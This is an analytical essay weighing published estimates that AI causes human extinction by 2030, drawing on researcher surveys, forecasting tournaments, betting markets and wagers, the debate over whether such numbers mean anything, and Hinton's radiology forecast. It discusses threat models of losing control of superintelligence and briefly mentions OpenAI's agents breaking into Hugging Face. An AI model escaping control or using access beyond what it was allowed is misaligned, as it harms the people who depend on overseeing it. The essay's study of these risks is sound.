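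The same researcher takes seriously the sceptics' arguments that language models still need enormous amounts of data to become competent, that they learn only superficially after training, and that their high benchmark scores may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate new situations. He used to expect these weaknesses to limit the danger, but no longer does.

A company that found something wrong could stop, but Christiano thinks stopping halfway through an intelligence explosion would be painful and might not work, because security at the laboratories is so weak that a rival could steal the models or the methods and carry on. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano thinks better security would take months, possibly six to twelve, and wants the companies to stop improving their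 training algorithms until they have it.

Christiano says the pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. In his September statement, he wrote that developers have a lot of power to make things safer on their own, including by slowing down. Huang also says the companies can choose, but he would have them stop only when they cannot control a system, whereas Christiano wants them to stop this work now. Hinton is hopeful about governments in the long run, because no country wants AI to replace humanity, but he is unsure whether they will act in time.

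The last step in the argument is that losing control of AI would lead to mass death. Hinton mentioned dangers ranging from cyberattacks to a lethal virus designed by AI. MIRI expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Christiano is more cautious. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and adds that "most people could die". He doesn't say that everyone would die or that mass death is certain, so a person could accept his 15% estimate and still give a much lower figure for the event Huang ruled out.

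### What would have to happen before 2030

For Huang to be wrong, an AI system would have to become able to kill everyone, and then do so or help someone do so, by the end of 2030. That timetable depends mostly on how soon AI takes over AI research. If OpenAI's systems could fully automate AI research by March 2028, 18 months after Christiano's statement, and superintelligence followed within six months, more than two years would remain before the deadline. If full automation came four years after the statement and superintelligence took another six months, it would arrive in early 2031, and Huang would be right about 2030 even if the rest of the argument were correct.

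Human researchers could build a sufficiently dangerous system without automated research, though they would have less help in doing so by 2030. A person could also use AI to make a weapon without the AI having aims of its own, although killing every human being is much harder than killing millions.

A dangerous system would still have to arrive before 2030, but imperfect tests and competition between companies already exist and would only have to last until it did. Better tests, or an agreement to slow down that companies kept, could break this part of the chain, and Huang is calling for better tests.

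The deaths would also have to follow soon after the loss of control. Christiano's three-year period ends 15 months before the end of 2030, so if people lost control of an AI system at the end of that period, it would have 15 months to kill everyone. It might wait longer, for instance if it still depended on people to run power stations and make chips.

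## Estimates from surveys, forecasting tournaments and bets

Most surveys, forecasting tournaments and betting markets on AI risk cover this century or the next hundred years. The few that cover 2030 have produced estimates ranging from one in a million to 12%.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that was then the largest of AI researchers. The organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, such as the NeurIPS conference. They had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). The invitation was vague about the topic, and the organisers offered $50 for taking part.

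Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about the worst outcomes. All three described "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
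| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The means are two to three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers, which raise a mean but barely move a median. The respondents did not agree closely. On the general question with no deadline, half gave 5% or less and at least a quarter gave 19% or more. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

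The answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, both in 2023 and in a smaller survey the year before, perhaps because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline to the broader question left the median at 5%. Either respondents expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

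None of the three wordings referred to 2030, so a researcher who gave 5% could still agree with Huang. The 5% also covers more than extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in an October 2025 *FAQ* from her research group, AI Impacts, that it was unclear how much of the probability respondents had put on literal extinction, and that there was some evidence the share was low.

Some critics think the survey was slanted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many unworried researchers also declined, the sample would overrepresent worried ones.

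Grace has a good answer to the objection that worried researchers were more likely to respond. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit when they saw the questions about extinction. The median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken part to sound an alarm. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often and gave higher estimates, which would have lowered the overall result. Grace also points out that a larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%.

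People who write "5%" may not mean one in twenty. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published an experiment in which college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X".

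Grace doubts that AI researchers make an error of this size. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would presumably round it to 0% or 1%, and the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. As far as she knew, nobody had replicated such a large effect. Her argument makes it unlikely that 5% stands for one in 15 million, but people may still use 5% loosely, to mean a small chance that is too big to ignore.

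### Surveys since 2023

The 2023 survey is now best read as a record of opinion at the time. Its respondents thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Three years later, AI systems were producing the mathematical results that Christiano cited.

Expecting faster progress does not necessarily make researchers more worried. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median risk estimate did not change. On a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines, the average probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

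Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by May 2026. By then, people were betting on them at Manifold, a website where users trade on forecasts with play money. Traders in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) gave a 69% chance that the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes would be above 5%. One trader who bet against this argued that the median would stay at 5% because respondents use that number as a placeholder for "small but non-negligible".

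A survey from November 2026 suggests that researchers have become more cautious, though it gives no new estimate of the probability of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable AI. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The samples and questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

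In the same month, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reported the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the general question from the 2023 survey. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because language models are trained on overlapping collections of text, including what people have written about p(doom).

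Who is surveyed affects the estimate much more than whether it is reported as a median or a mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the one Grace and colleagues asked. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. Part of the difference may come from changes to the question and two more years of AI progress, but people who attend an event about existential risk are also likely to be worried about it.

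People who enjoy forecasting AI may be just as unrepresentative. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do all human work would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The typical participant was a junior AI professional with views common in the AI safety community.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

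From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by choosing people for their accuracy and making them defend their answers. It brought together superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another as well as for their forecasts. After months of debate, the two groups' forecasts were hardly any closer, and they disagreed most about AI.

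*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median specialist put it at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe, which could leave most people alive, the figures were 20% and 9%. AI is only one possible cause, so if the superforecasters answered consistently, their median estimate for extinction by AI this century was at most 1%.

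Tournament participants also estimated the chance of extinction caused by AI before the end of 2030, which is very nearly the event Huang ruled out. The median superforecaster put the chance at one in a million, or 0.0001%.

The superforecasters' answers had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.6 percentage points, so at least one of them must have given a probability of 2.6% or more. Because probabilities can't exceed 100%, the mean must also have been at least about 0.07%, roughly 700 times the median. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the group's estimate for 2030 as "one in a million", using the median, or "at least one in 1,500", using the mean.

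The superforecasters had earned that name by forecasting accurately on questions that resolve within a few years, usually about events with some precedent, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. They also gave these answers before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their estimate of one in a million predates most of the progress that alarmed Coxon and Hubinger.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts about the future of AI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks that 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that AI has followed a scenario of "rapid" progress. This is a forecast of the panel's opinions, not a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute originally presented the figure as a plain probability, and changed the wording in November 2025 after a critic objected. The figure also concerns what AI will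 be able to do, and very capable AI would not necessarily cause human extinction.

### Forecasting websites and markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it combines and checks against events. In March 2026 its users gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The question, as described there, is not limited to AI. This is five times the superforecasters' median of 1%, but the Metaculus question also counts near-extinction, and very high forecasts raise a mean more than a median.

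*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an older, undated summary of other Metaculus questions, reports what users predicted would happen if AI did cause a catastrophe. The median date was between 2035 and 2037, but the most likely years were 2027 to 2030. These predictions are consistent if forecasters expected the danger to peak in the next few years and then stay lower for a long time. They also gave a 50% chance that an extreme AI disaster, if one happened, would wipe out most of humanity. These estimates don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who thinks one very unlikely could accept all of them.

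In September 2024, a Manifold market listed beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 at 7%. Another Manifold market on nearly the same question stood at 12%. The main difference was that Manifold would cancel the second market in 2027 and return everyone's stakes.

In March 2025 a small Manifold market, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, was priced at 5%. It covered any case in which AI killed that many people within three months. That would presumably include most ways for AI to wipe out humanity, as well as many disasters that left billions alive, so its price should have been higher than 7%. The two prices were six months apart and opinions may have changed, but the mismatch is a reason not to take the prices literally.

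On most subjects, a market can correct such errors because people who spot them can profit by trading against them. But someone who buys because they think 7% is far too low can't collect their winnings if AI kills everyone. They can profit only by selling to a more worried buyer before then.

People who think the price is far too high have little reason to push it down, because the return is small. At 7%, a bet against extinction costs 93 units of play money and returns 100 in 2030. For someone who bet in September 2024 and was certain of winning, that is about 1.4% a year. Most traders can do better on questions that resolve in a few months. A longer deadline lowers the return further. In June 2026, Manifold showed a price of 14% on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. At that price, a sceptic who bet against it would earn about 0.2% a year.

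These markets also have odd settlement rules. In the comments on a market about human extinction before 2030, Manifold users concluded that a buyer might win if every human had been uploaded to a computer, because the rules counted only biological humans.

*scrooge mcduck's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, concludes that prices on AI extinction behave more like opinion polls than like market forecasts. That seems right, though the only people polled are those who choose to bet play money on the question. The 7% shows that some of them took the possibility seriously in 2024, but not that they arrived at the figure by weighing the evidence.

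### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

A bet can avoid part of this problem if the person betting that the world will end is paid first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear of AI fanciful, paid him $100. In return, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

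In a bet on the end of the world, the person who doubts it will happen pays first, because the other person could not collect afterwards. Caplan states the rule in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." Yudkowsky received $100 up front, so he could spend it before the world ends if he is right.

Under the bet's strict definition, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. He also technically wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, although Huang would be wrong in that case. The bet expires a year before the end of 2030.

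Caplan staked $100 to gain another $100, which looks like an even bet, but he has to wait 13 years for it. Suppose that, if the world were certain to survive, he would want a yearly return of r above inflation simply for waiting. If p is the chance that AI ends the world in time, the bet is fair when:

200 × (1 − p) = 100 × (1 + r)^13

If he wants no return for waiting, p is 50%. If he wants 2% a year, p is about 35%, and if he wants 5%, p is about 6%. At 5.5%, p falls to zero, because $100 earning that rate would double by 2030 without the bet. Several readers pointed out that Yudkowsky might forget to pay or be unable to. If there is a 10% chance of that, the 35% figure drops to 28%.

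Even these figures assume that Caplan would otherwise have spent the money. If he would have invested it, p does not affect the choice, because the investment would also be worthless if the world ended. He then has to compare only what the bet and the investment would return if the world survives. He therefore described the bet as mainly a wager that interest rates, after inflation, would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage if the world ended either.

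Yudkowsky's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of his probability estimate. In a comment below Caplan's post, he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He half-jokingly wanted to use Caplan's winning record to help humanity survive, and said the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. Neither 35% nor any other number derived from the bet's price should therefore be treated as his p(doom) for 2030.

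Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, later accepted the same terms from Caplan, taking $250 against $500. In 2024 he agreed to a larger, shorter-term bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. His opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn or his heirs will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if any of them are alive at the end of 2027.

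Doubling the money in less than four years is a return of about 20% a year, so ordinary interest matters much less. A person who wanted 2% a year for waiting would have to put the chance of extinction before 2028 at about 46% to break even. Colbourn may also have accepted because money for a campaign against dangerous AI is worth more to him before the danger arrives. The doubter guessed that the risk of extinction was one in ten million a year over the next ten years, or one in a million over the decade. The median superforecaster gave the same one-in-a-million figure for AI by the end of 2030.

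### How close the estimates for 2030 come to zero

| Group | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | AI causes human extinction | End of 2030 | 0.0001% | 2022 |
| Manifold traders | AI wipes out humanity | Start of 2030 | 7% | September 2024 |
| Manifold traders, with stakes returned in 2027 | AI wipes out humanity | "By 2030" | 12% | September 2024 |
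| Manifold traders | AI kills more than 5% of humans within three months | Start of 2030 | 5% | March 2025 |

The 7% price is 70,000 times the superforecasters' median. Rapid AI progress in the two years between them could justify some increase, but most of the gap probably comes from who took part and what they stood to gain. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy and had to defend their answers, so their estimate deserves more weight than the market prices. However, it is the oldest in the table, and people with the same skills might give a higher one today.

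Seven tournament participants gave a probability of exactly zero for extinction by AI before 2100, which implies zero for 2030 as well. Among the others, the middle 90% of answers for 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Some AI researchers who answered Grace's survey also entered 0%, although she suspects that many of them would have written a tiny fraction of a percent if they had thought in such terms.

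No group's estimate was zero. A group's median is zero only if about half of its members say zero, and its mean is zero only if all of them do. But the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022 was 0.0001%, which is consistent with Huang's 0% if he was rounding to the nearest whole percentage point.

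## Whether such probabilities have a scientific basis

Huang, Hubinger and the superforecasters all gave a probability for an event that has never happened. In the week after Hubinger's post, several technology writers argued that nobody should give such probabilities in public.

### The case against giving a number

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argued that a percentage implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. In the debates over COVID, he wrote, epidemiologists could study whole populations, compare earlier outbreaks and draw on well-tested biology. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Yet most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate.

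Shendruk made a similar argument two days later. Forecasters get the chance of rain from physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than a hundred years of aviation data, but p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". She drew on an earlier essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that the people who make them have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

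Probabilities that other people can check usually come from one of two methods. Insurers count past house fires. Nuclear reactor designers have too few meltdowns to count, so they work out how often each pump and valve fails and combine the results. Neither method works for the risk from superintelligence, because nobody has built one yet, so there are no safe or unsafe cases to count, and researchers have no accepted model. One could build a rough model from Christiano's November remarks, but its inputs are also guesses.

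The forecasts are also nearly impossible to score. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to check the forecasts. Survival would be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over a decade, another gives it 0%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first has given survival a 90% chance and the second 100%, so if the decade passes without extinction, the listener's confidence in the second should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

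Bryan Cantrill, another software engineer, was more troubled by the lack of an explanation than by the number. In "The contagion of fear", which Willison (2026) quotes at length on his blog, he complains that people who predict extinction never properly explain how it would happen. Coxon mentioned hacked infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without elaborating, and Cantrill points out that Coxon is an expert on neither, "nor, for that matter, on extinction". Cantrill had once caused a needless panic among less technical people, and he concluded that experts must be most careful when they raise an alarm. On a podcast, he asked for a biologist or someone with experience of bioweapons to weigh in. That is a fair request. Unlike a demand for data on past extinctions, it can be met, because a biologist can say which steps in making a weapon are hard and whether AI makes them easier.

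Shendruk also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The public AI Incident Database lists more than 1,600 incidents. In one case she cites, scammers used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Such cases are a reason to spend less time on p(doom), but they aren't evidence of how high the probability is.

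### What a number can do without data

Gold acknowledges that technical people often put numbers on uncertain beliefs, and that this can help them compare beliefs and update them when new information arrives. On this view, named after the eighteenth-century statistician Thomas Bayes, a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, so it needs no past cases. But it must obey the rules of probability. Someone who puts extinction at 10% within a decade and 5% within a century has made a mistake, which is easy to see because the beliefs are stated as numbers. Hubinger wrote "I personally think" before his figure, so he presented it as a belief of this kind, even if readers understood it differently.

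Warnings given in words, which Gold prefers to numbers, can hide disagreement. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks, and Huang told CBS that the concern about safety was not wrong. Hubinger could agree with both statements. The size of his disagreement with Huang becomes clear only when Hubinger says "more than 10%" and Huang says "0%".

Decisions need a probability too, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose governments could halve the risk of extinction by slowing AI development, and that the resulting delays to medicines and loss of income would do as much harm as a million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the slowdown is worth it if the risk is above one in 4,000, or 0.025%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, unless it doubts that the slowdown would work.

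The same example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about policy. Hubinger's 10% is 400 times the threshold, while the superforecasters' one in a million is 1/250 of it. Their deadlines differ, but far too little to explain the gap, so the decision depends on whose guess the government adopts. A government can reasonably refuse to base a costly policy on one person's estimate. It can still take measures cheap enough to justify at much lower estimates, such as requiring outside audits, which Huang also supports.

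Gold's point about expertise is weaker. He notes that Hubinger finished university in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. But Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, found 10% reasonable. A better reason for doubt is that knowing how to build AI does not make someone a good forecaster. Shendruk points out that Grace and colleagues conceded this about the researchers they surveyed.

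People like Hubinger may be more useful as witnesses than as forecasters. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Other people can check that claim, which is about his own employer and field.

### The same objection to 0%

Huang's 0% is not based on past cases or a model either. The absence of past extinctions does not support an estimate of zero, just as a new airliner's lack of crashes before its first flight is not evidence that it is safe. Cantrill's rule that people who raise an alarm must justify it is a good one for public speech. Applied to probabilities, it means that a person without evidence should give no number, which is different from giving zero. Zero is also a stronger claim than a tiny number, because no later evidence can raise a probability of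 zero.

Huang told Klein, "Enough predictions," three days after CBS broadcast a prediction of his own. The most charitable reading is that he objected only to frightening predictions and meant "0%" as an emphatic way of telling people not to worry. Even on that reading, Hinton was more careful, since he called his own figure a "wild guess".

Huang does not oppose forecasting in general. At the All-In Summit, he proposed that people record all these predictions and check in a few years which were right, according to a condensed Chinese transcript in *黄仁勋再谈AI危险论* (杨亮, 2026). He also said he would bet that the laboratories can control and prevent safety incidents. Recording forecasts and betting on them are both sensible, but they require people to keep making forecasts, including alarming ones. His proposal would also mean recording his own 0% alongside Hinton's 10% to 20%.

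### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

Scribner reported that Huang told Klein the doomers' record was "literally horrible". According to 杨亮's transcript, the failures Huang had listed at the summit included forecasts that AI would replace radiologists within five years, write 90% of code within six to twelve months and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within six to nine months.

The list is less damning than it sounds. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei gave five years, not nine months, for the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and those five years are not over. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the forecast about code was premature but not foolish. All three forecasts are also about work rather than the end of the world.

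Radiology is Huang's best example. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio and the AI researcher Richard Sutton were on stage with Hinton and that neither objected. A post on a rationalist forum, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, puts the ten-year deadline at November 2026, so it has only just passed.

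Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI could learn to diagnose from images. But whether medical schools should stop training radiologists also depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators behave, and he knew much less about that.

The advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the number at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had grown by 55%, to 400, by May 2025. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Hospitals still could not find enough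 radiologists. In May 2026 a recruitment firm counted 7,469 open jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Mousa gives several reasons. Most AI models in hospitals detect a single finding in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. American regulators set a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the government health programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

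Doctors also order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Radiologists do more than read scans. The labour economist David Autor, quoted in New Savanna (2025), says that predictions of job losses often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do". Mousa cites a 2012 study in which image interpretation took up 36% of radiologists' time, whereas the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, estimates that performing and interpreting scans together take up two-thirds. He projects that AI will cut the hours radiologists need for today's work by 33% (range 14% to 49%) within five years. He still thinks job losses are unlikely, because he expects growth in the number of scans to offset the hours saved.

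The technical prediction was closer to correct. By 2017, a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Difficult cases of many kinds took AI much longer. In 2025, nine years after Hinton's prediction, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested doctors and general-purpose AI models on 50 of them. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

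The gap then narrowed quickly. In a 2026 version of the test with 200 cases and 16 models, the best model nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. When the researchers also deducted points for confident mistakes, the radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758. Developers have since released stronger models.

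Doing well in a hospital is harder than doing well on selected cases. In the 1990s, software that helped doctors read mammograms did well in trials, but clinics that adopted it carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Current systems seem to be better. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI read the mammograms first. Using AI this way cut the reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms.

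Hinton admitted part of his mistake in May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Huang agrees with him about the direction. He told Fridman that the people who predicted AI would take over the reading of scans "were absolutely right", and called computer vision "completely superhuman" (quoted in Lockwood). The results on difficult cases don't support "completely", but given these statements, Huang can hardly cite radiology as proof that Hinton misjudges what AI will be able to do.

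The case does show that Hinton can be overconfident about dates, which matters now that he thinks AI may threaten humanity within ten years. He was roughly right about AI but wrong about its effect on a field he knew less well. The argument for extinction is open to the same error, because the steps from very capable AI to everyone's death involve biology, weapons and infrastructure, which are outside AI researchers' field. Cantrill makes this criticism of Coxon.

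But most of what protected radiologists' jobs would not protect anyone from a dangerous AI system. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that legal and insurance barriers make radiology a poor guide even to other occupations. Those barriers did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. The two forecasts also differ in strength. Hinton presented his radiology forecast as obvious, so a single outcome could refute it. Survival would not refute a 10% estimate of extinction, because that estimate already treats extinction as unlikely.

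### How forecasters did on AI progress

One man's forecast about one profession is little evidence to judge by. The Forecasting Research Institute has a broader record, because its 2022 tournament included short-term questions as well as questions about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on difficult tests, and in each case it did better than most participants had expected. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

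| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters were also less worried, so the group closer to Huang's view of the risk had the worse record on these questions. Hinton made the opposite mistake in 2016, when he expected too much too soon.

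Over all 38 questions, however, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists.

People who forecast well in the short term were about as worried about extinction as people who forecast badly. The institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of several long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. So the results don't justify Huang in dismissing worried people as bad forecasters, or worried people in dismissing the superforecasters.

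The results on questions with known answers do counter one of Shendruk's points, that combining experts' guesses turns many baseless numbers into a single baseless number. Combining helped a lot, and the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, and even the median did not beat the trend rule. For extinction, the first rule predicts that humanity survives. The second gives no clear prediction, because nobody knows how to convert a trend in test scores into a number of deaths.

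The superforecasters' surprise at AI's progress is a reason to raise their estimate for 2030, though perhaps not by much. In 2022 they gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, existed. The specialists gave 9%. If AI can cause extinction only once AGI exists, the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million by 2030 implies a risk of about one in 10,000 given AGI by then. This figure is rough because it comes from dividing one median by another. Someone who kept the one in 10,000 but was now certain that AGI would arrive by 2030 would put the risk at 0.01%, which is a hundred times the original estimate but still rounds to 0%.

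Most of the disagreement with Hubinger or Christiano must therefore be about how dangerous AGI would be once it existed, and none of the 38 questions tested that. The question about Bostrom and AGI is due to be resolved in 2030, along with many others from the tournament. The institute then plans to check whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who don't.

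## What the published numbers imply for 2030

Most of the published estimates cover a longer period than Huang's prediction, so comparing them with his 0% requires an assumption about when the danger would come. Shendruk skipped that step when she changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". VandeHei and Allen did much the same when they wrote that three Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

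The change matters because risk accumulates. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, only about four of which come before the end of 2030. If the risk were the same every year, Shendruk's version, 10% by the end of 2030, would imply a ten-year risk of about 22%. Hubinger's own figure, if taken as exactly 10%, implies only that the risk by the end of 2030 is between zero and 10%. A more precise estimate depends on how he would spread the risk over the decade, which he did not say.

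### Converting a ten-year estimate

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of the event happening in a given year, if it has not happened before, is the same every year. A 10% risk over ten years leaves a 90% chance of survival. Ten equal yearly chances of survival must multiply to 90%, so each is about 98.95%, and the hazard rate is about 1.05% a year.

In general, if P is the probability over the full period of T years, the probability over a shorter period of t years is:

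P(t) = 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

Hubinger's post was published about 3.3 years before 1 January 2030 and 4.3 years before the end of 2030. The formula gives a risk of 3.4% by the earlier date and 4.4% by the later one. Taking 43% of his 10% gives nearly the same answer for the later date, but this shortcut is inaccurate for large estimates. For a 90% risk over ten years, the formula gives 63% after 4.3 years, while the shortcut gives 39%.

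Hardly anyone believes that today's models are as dangerous as those of 2036 will be, as a constant rate would imply. According to GDN Online, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that the technology might soon improve itself to the point of threatening humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

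A hazard rate that starts at zero and rises steadily fits those views better. On a graph, the accumulated risk is then the area of a triangle, which grows with the square of time, so the exponent changes:

P(t) = 1 − (1 − P)^((t/T)²)

If the annual risk rises from about 0.1% in the first year to 2% in the tenth, Hubinger's 10% estimate implies a risk of 1.1% by 1 January 2030 and 1.9% by the end of that year.

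The table applies these formulas, and three variations on them, to a 10% risk over ten years. Hubinger did not state any of these calculated values.

| Assumed timing of the danger | By 1 January 2030 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Same every year | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Rises steadily from zero in September 2026 | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| None before 2029, then the same every year | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| None before 2029, then rises steadily | 0.2% | 0.7% |
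| The same every year from 2027 to 2030, then none | 7.6% | 10% |

### Early and late danger

The fourth row roughly fits the view of people who expect dangerous systems only late in the decade. On that view, the early years add no risk because no system could yet kill everyone, so almost all of the 10% must fall after 2030.

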